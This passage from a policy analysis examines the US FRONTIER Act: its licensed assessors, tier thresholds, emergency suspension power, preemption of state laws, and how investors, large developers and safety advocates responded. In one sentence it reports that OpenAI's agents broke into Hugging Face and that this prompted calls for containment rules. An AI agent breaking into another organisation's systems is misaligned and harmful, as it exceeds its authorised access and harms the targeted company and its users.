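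This is the strongest remaining version of Perault's concern about the sixth company at the frontier. That company would have spent at least $10 billion in three years, so it would no longer be little in any ordinary sense. Congress could solve the problem by extending the deadline whenever no licensed IVO has capacity.

The bill does more to help the assessor market grow. It lets an IVO hire subcontractors for specialised work and protects it from most lawsuits over disasters. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are. The office could recommend changes but could not license another IVO or limit prices.

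One rule might reduce the supply of verification. The regulator must revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This is a reasonable way to punish careless work, but it also gives an IVO a reason to list every conceivable weakness and to prefer familiar clients to a newcomer with unusual methods. If there were only two IVOs and one lost its licence, all its clients would need the other at the same time.

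Startup groups have often warned that regulators would lower a threshold after a law passes. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, so an incumbent could not lobby the department to bring a smaller rival under the law. Parshall wants the department to be able to lower the computing threshold but not raise it. That would help if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, but it would also create the uncertainty that startup investors fear. Congress could lower the thresholds even without this change.

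An incumbent might instead lobby to raise the thresholds until it was exempt. This should be difficult for a company like OpenAI, because the bill directs the Under Secretary to cover the developers whose work poses a catastrophic risk. It might be easier for a company that had only just entered the top tier.

Falling computing prices would bring more companies into the lowest tier, whose threshold is a fixed number of operations, but not into the upper two, which also depend on dollars spent. Inflation would slowly bring companies into those two, because the dollar figures don't adjust automatically. The Under Secretary must review all the thresholds at least every two years.

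Startups that rent a model are the most exposed to the emergency power. If the Secretary suspended one of OpenAI's models, thousands of companies could lose access on the same day, and only OpenAI would have the right to a hearing. The bill lets the Secretary limit an order to certain users or uses, so existing customers could keep a model while new ones were refused, but it doesn't require the Secretary to consider customers.

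A startup running its own copy of an open-weight model could probably keep it. An order applies to modified versions of the model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. A startup that downloaded the weights months before the order and had no further dealings with the developer doesn't obviously belong to any of these groups. This limit makes open weights safer for the startup, but it also makes the order less useful against a criminal who has a copy.

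### What would happen to state laws

The July bill would stop states from setting their own rules for AI developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and an Illinois law, SB 315, as targets. But the clause bars "new substantive obligations", which a court could read as leaving those older laws in place, so the sponsors should clarify their intention.

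Large developers would gain the most from a single rule because those state laws put most of their duties on them. The state costs that worry Engine come mainly from rules on privacy and automated decisions, most of which the bill would leave in place. A small developer would still gain some protection, since the ban on state frontier rules has no size threshold. For example, a state could not require a laboratory that trains $20 million models to hire a safety auditor.

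Parshall also warns that nothing makes the ban conditional on the federal duties, so if a court struck down the disclosure rules, states might still be unable to replace them.

### How investors and the large developers have responded

Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Engine and David Sacks, the venture investor who has advised Trump on AI, don't appear to have published positions on the FRONTIER Act. Their earlier statements suggest where they would agree and disagree with it.

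The report that the bill requires from the smallest developers is close to the disclosure that a16z proposed in December 2025. Both include the model's release date, intended uses and languages. The firm also wanted Congress to take the lead over the states. It would be much less likely to support compulsory audits and licensed assessors. Perault regards a compulsory government benchmark as licensing, and he has objected to rules that cover only three to five companies, which is about the size of the bill's top tier.

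Other companies have complained about the cost. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry criticism of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". The July version partly answered that criticism by requiring licensed assessors only at a much higher tier. But it also brought companies with under $500 million in annual revenue into the middle tier if they spend enough on AI, and those companies still need yearly audits.

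The largest developers seem more willing to accept such duties. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes Palo Alto, said in September that both large AI developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside auditing. He didn't name the developers. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and a statutory power to block dangerous models, while Altman had become less enthusiastic about licensing since 2023.

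Support of this kind is weak evidence that incumbents want to keep startups out. Andreessen's theory predicts that incumbents will ask for rules whose costs fall more heavily on smaller rivals, but here the heaviest costs fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and a few companies of similar size. A much smaller startup could release its model with a short report while its large competitors paid for continuous assessment.

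The large developers could still have selfish reasons for supporting the bill that don't depend on harming startups. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue lost a fifth of its usual revenue for 18 days, the length of the June shutdown. It would lose about $197 million. If the bill's limits on official power reliably prevented such a shutdown, assessments costing $20 million a year would be worth the money whenever the chance of a shutdown would otherwise be above about 10 per cent a year. A single federal rule could also save the developer money.

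Capture could still happen when the Under Secretary writes the detailed rules. Safety frameworks have to draw on "widely-accepted" industry practices, which come largely from the biggest developers. If the Under Secretary made OpenAI's internal procedures the minimum for every company in the middle tier, a growing company would have to copy a much larger competitor. Lobbying for such rules, or for a law that covered smaller developers or restricted open weights, would be better evidence of capture than support for the bill itself.

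Safety advocates have mostly asked for a stronger bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but doubted that it would entirely satisfy either safety advocates or large technology companies.

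### After the November election

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. That month Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December, Saxena reported.

After the Democrats won the House, the partnership behind the bill began to weaken. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

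It would also override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Large developers would lose much of the benefit of a single rule, so their reaction should show how much their support depended on having one. Startups would lose the July version's protection against states that wanted to regulate smaller developers.

Trump would still have to sign any bill, unless Congress overrode his veto. In February his administration called a Utah bill "unfixable", although the bill's heaviest duties applied only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A federal law that let states pass stricter bills like Utah's would probably meet the same resistance.

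The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, like S. 2938, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Trahan could then reintroduce her version in a House with a Democratic majority. Obernolte's support would matter less there than it did in July, but the bill would still need some Republican votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.
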